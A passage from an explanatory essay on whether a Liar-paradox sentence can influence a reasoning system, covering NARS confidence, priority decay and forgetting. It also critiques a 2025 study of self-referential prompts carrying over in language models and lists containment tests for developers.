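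L can also affect behaviour through conditionals. From "if the alarm rings, then L" and "if L, then opening the door leads to G", each at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, deduction gives "if the alarm rings, then opening the door leads to G" with a confidence of 0.81. The calculation doesn't use L's own truth value, because L only connects the two conditionals. If the system then hears the alarm, with a confidence of 0.9, it can conclude with a confidence of 0.73 that opening the door leads to G.

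The system couldn't learn the first conditional by observing alarms, because induction would require evidence for L. But a user or another program could enter it. So a designer who wants to keep L out of decisions has to check beliefs that mention L as well as the belief in L itself.

### Events involving L

A system can also act on well-supported reports such as "a user asserted L" and "I have been thinking about L". If it has learnt that this user asserts L whenever a demonstration is about to begin, hearing L is a good reason to prepare for one. Zero confidence in L does not and should not prevent this.

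Such beliefs can even reduce the resources a system wastes on L. Wang expects most systems to have sensors that measure how busy they are and how far they have met their current goals, and expects the control mechanism to use these readings when it allocates resources. A system that notices it has worked on L for a long time without progress could decide to give L less attention, in which case L would have changed the system's behaviour for the better.

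A report that a user asserted L can also trigger an action. If somebody teaches the system "when a user asserts L, open the door", the rule works as it would with any other sentence, because it depends on the system observing the user's assertion, not on whether L is true.

### Time and forgetting

Wang's claim assumes that the system does not spend too much time on paradoxical statements, but the time it spends depends on priority, not confidence. A designer could link the two by giving low-confidence conclusions lower priority. However, this would not limit the time spent on the question "Is L true?", because a question has no truth value.

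Another chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that a task's priority sets its processing speed relative to other tasks. Priority falls over time at a rate set by a second number, *durability*. It can also drop sharply when the system finds its best solution so far, though usually not to zero, because NARS never treats a solution as perfect and may look for a better one.

This sharp drop may never come for the Liar, because the system has no answer to find. In that case, only gradual decay lowers the question's priority. Suppose, for illustration, that a question about L starts at a priority of 0.8 and loses a tenth of its current priority at each step. After 42 steps it is below 0.01, the budget threshold in the Prolog version. Even if the question stayed in memory forever, its priorities over all steps would add up to no more than 8, the same total as ten steps at the starting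 priority.

The bound holds only if nothing renews the priority. If users repeated the question every ten steps and each repetition restored the priority to 0.8, it would average about 0.52 for as long as they continued. The system could also renew the priority itself if its reasoning about L kept producing new copies of the question and each copy added to the question's priority. How much time this takes from other work depends on how many tasks are competing.

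Limited storage helps, because Wang and colleagues have NARS remove beliefs and tasks whose priority falls below a threshold. But the system may delete its conclusion that L is paradoxical along with the question, and then have to repeat the analysis when somebody asks again. It would be better to keep the conclusion at a higher priority than the question.

Wang's claim about confidence follows from the system's logic, but the time condition, which limits wasted time, depends on its control mechanism. *PAGI TR 11*, a technical report on OpenNARS 3.1.0, describes the logic as relatively stable but the control mechanism as still under study and development.

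### Carry-over in language models

A language model doesn't store a confidence value for each sentence that a developer could set to zero. Text already in a conversation influences what the model writes next, even if the model would label that text false or meaningless if prompted to assess it. A developer can cap the length of the model's reasoning, but the cap applies to the whole response and doesn't reduce the influence of a particular sentence.

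*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) includes an experiment on this kind of carry-over. It used seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers first told each model to focus on its own focus and continuously feed its output back into its input. The model then answered fifty "paradoxical" prompts, each ending with a request to reflect on any sense of inner conflict.

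In the three control conditions, the model first wrote about the history of the Roman Empire, first generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the paradoxes. A language model then scored each reflection from 1 (no first-person feeling) to 5 (a rich description of a first-person feeling), regardless of how well the tested model had handled the paradox.

Scores were higher after the self-referential prompt than in every control condition, by 18.1 standard errors for the history control, 14.9 for the consciousness control and 6.1 for the condition with no earlier task. The last comparison is more informative because both control tasks produced lower average scores than no task, which exaggerates the prompt's effect when it is compared with them.

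Berg and colleagues interpret the result as a self-referential state that carries over into a different kind of task, but continued obedience to the first prompt would explain it more simply. That prompt told the models to stay with the present state, to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" and to keep following these instructions precisely. The scoring gave low marks to abstract, third-person answers, so a model that kept obeying the prompt would score higher. That would still be carry-over, but it would not require a special state.

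The experiment also can't show what effect the paradoxes had, because every condition used the same fifty and none used ordinary puzzles for comparison. Most of the fifty are instructions that contradict themselves, such as planning a city's total demolition without harming a single being, and none is a paradox in the sense of the Liar. One of the closest asks for a statement that insists it is consistent while admitting it is self-contradictory. A model can answer such requests by explaining that they are impossible, and that explanation does not undermine itself.

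The reported statistics also have a problem. The tests have 399 degrees of freedom, which would normally mean 400 matched pairs of scores, but seven models and fifty prompts give 350. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from the closed models is purely behavioural, and that the models may be imitating people's written descriptions of inner experience. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

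Testing whether a Liar sentence affects a language model's later work would require giving the model the same task after a Liar sentence, after an ordinary false sentence of similar length, and after no sentence. The scores should cover the accuracy and tone of its answers and the amount of text it needed to reach them.

### Checks for a given system

A developer can test containment directly. The first six checks apply to NARS and similar systems, and the last to language models.

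- **Premise:** Enter "if L then p" and leave L without evidence. The system should not become more confident in p.
- **Threshold:** Assert L, use the doubt operation on it, and see whether the system still acts on a plan that depends on L.
- **Contradiction:** Have two users assert L and "not L". Neither an unrelated statement nor one that shares a term with L should gain support.
- **Curry's sentence:** Enter its definition three times without asserting the sentence. The system should not come to believe B.
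- **Compounds:** "L or snow is white" should keep the support of its second half, and "L or the coin will land heads" should not gain support from a nearly worthless judgment about L.
- **Time:** Ask about L once, then repeatedly, and record how much processing time other tasks lose.
- **Carry-over:** Compare later answers after a Liar sentence with later answers after an ordinary false one.
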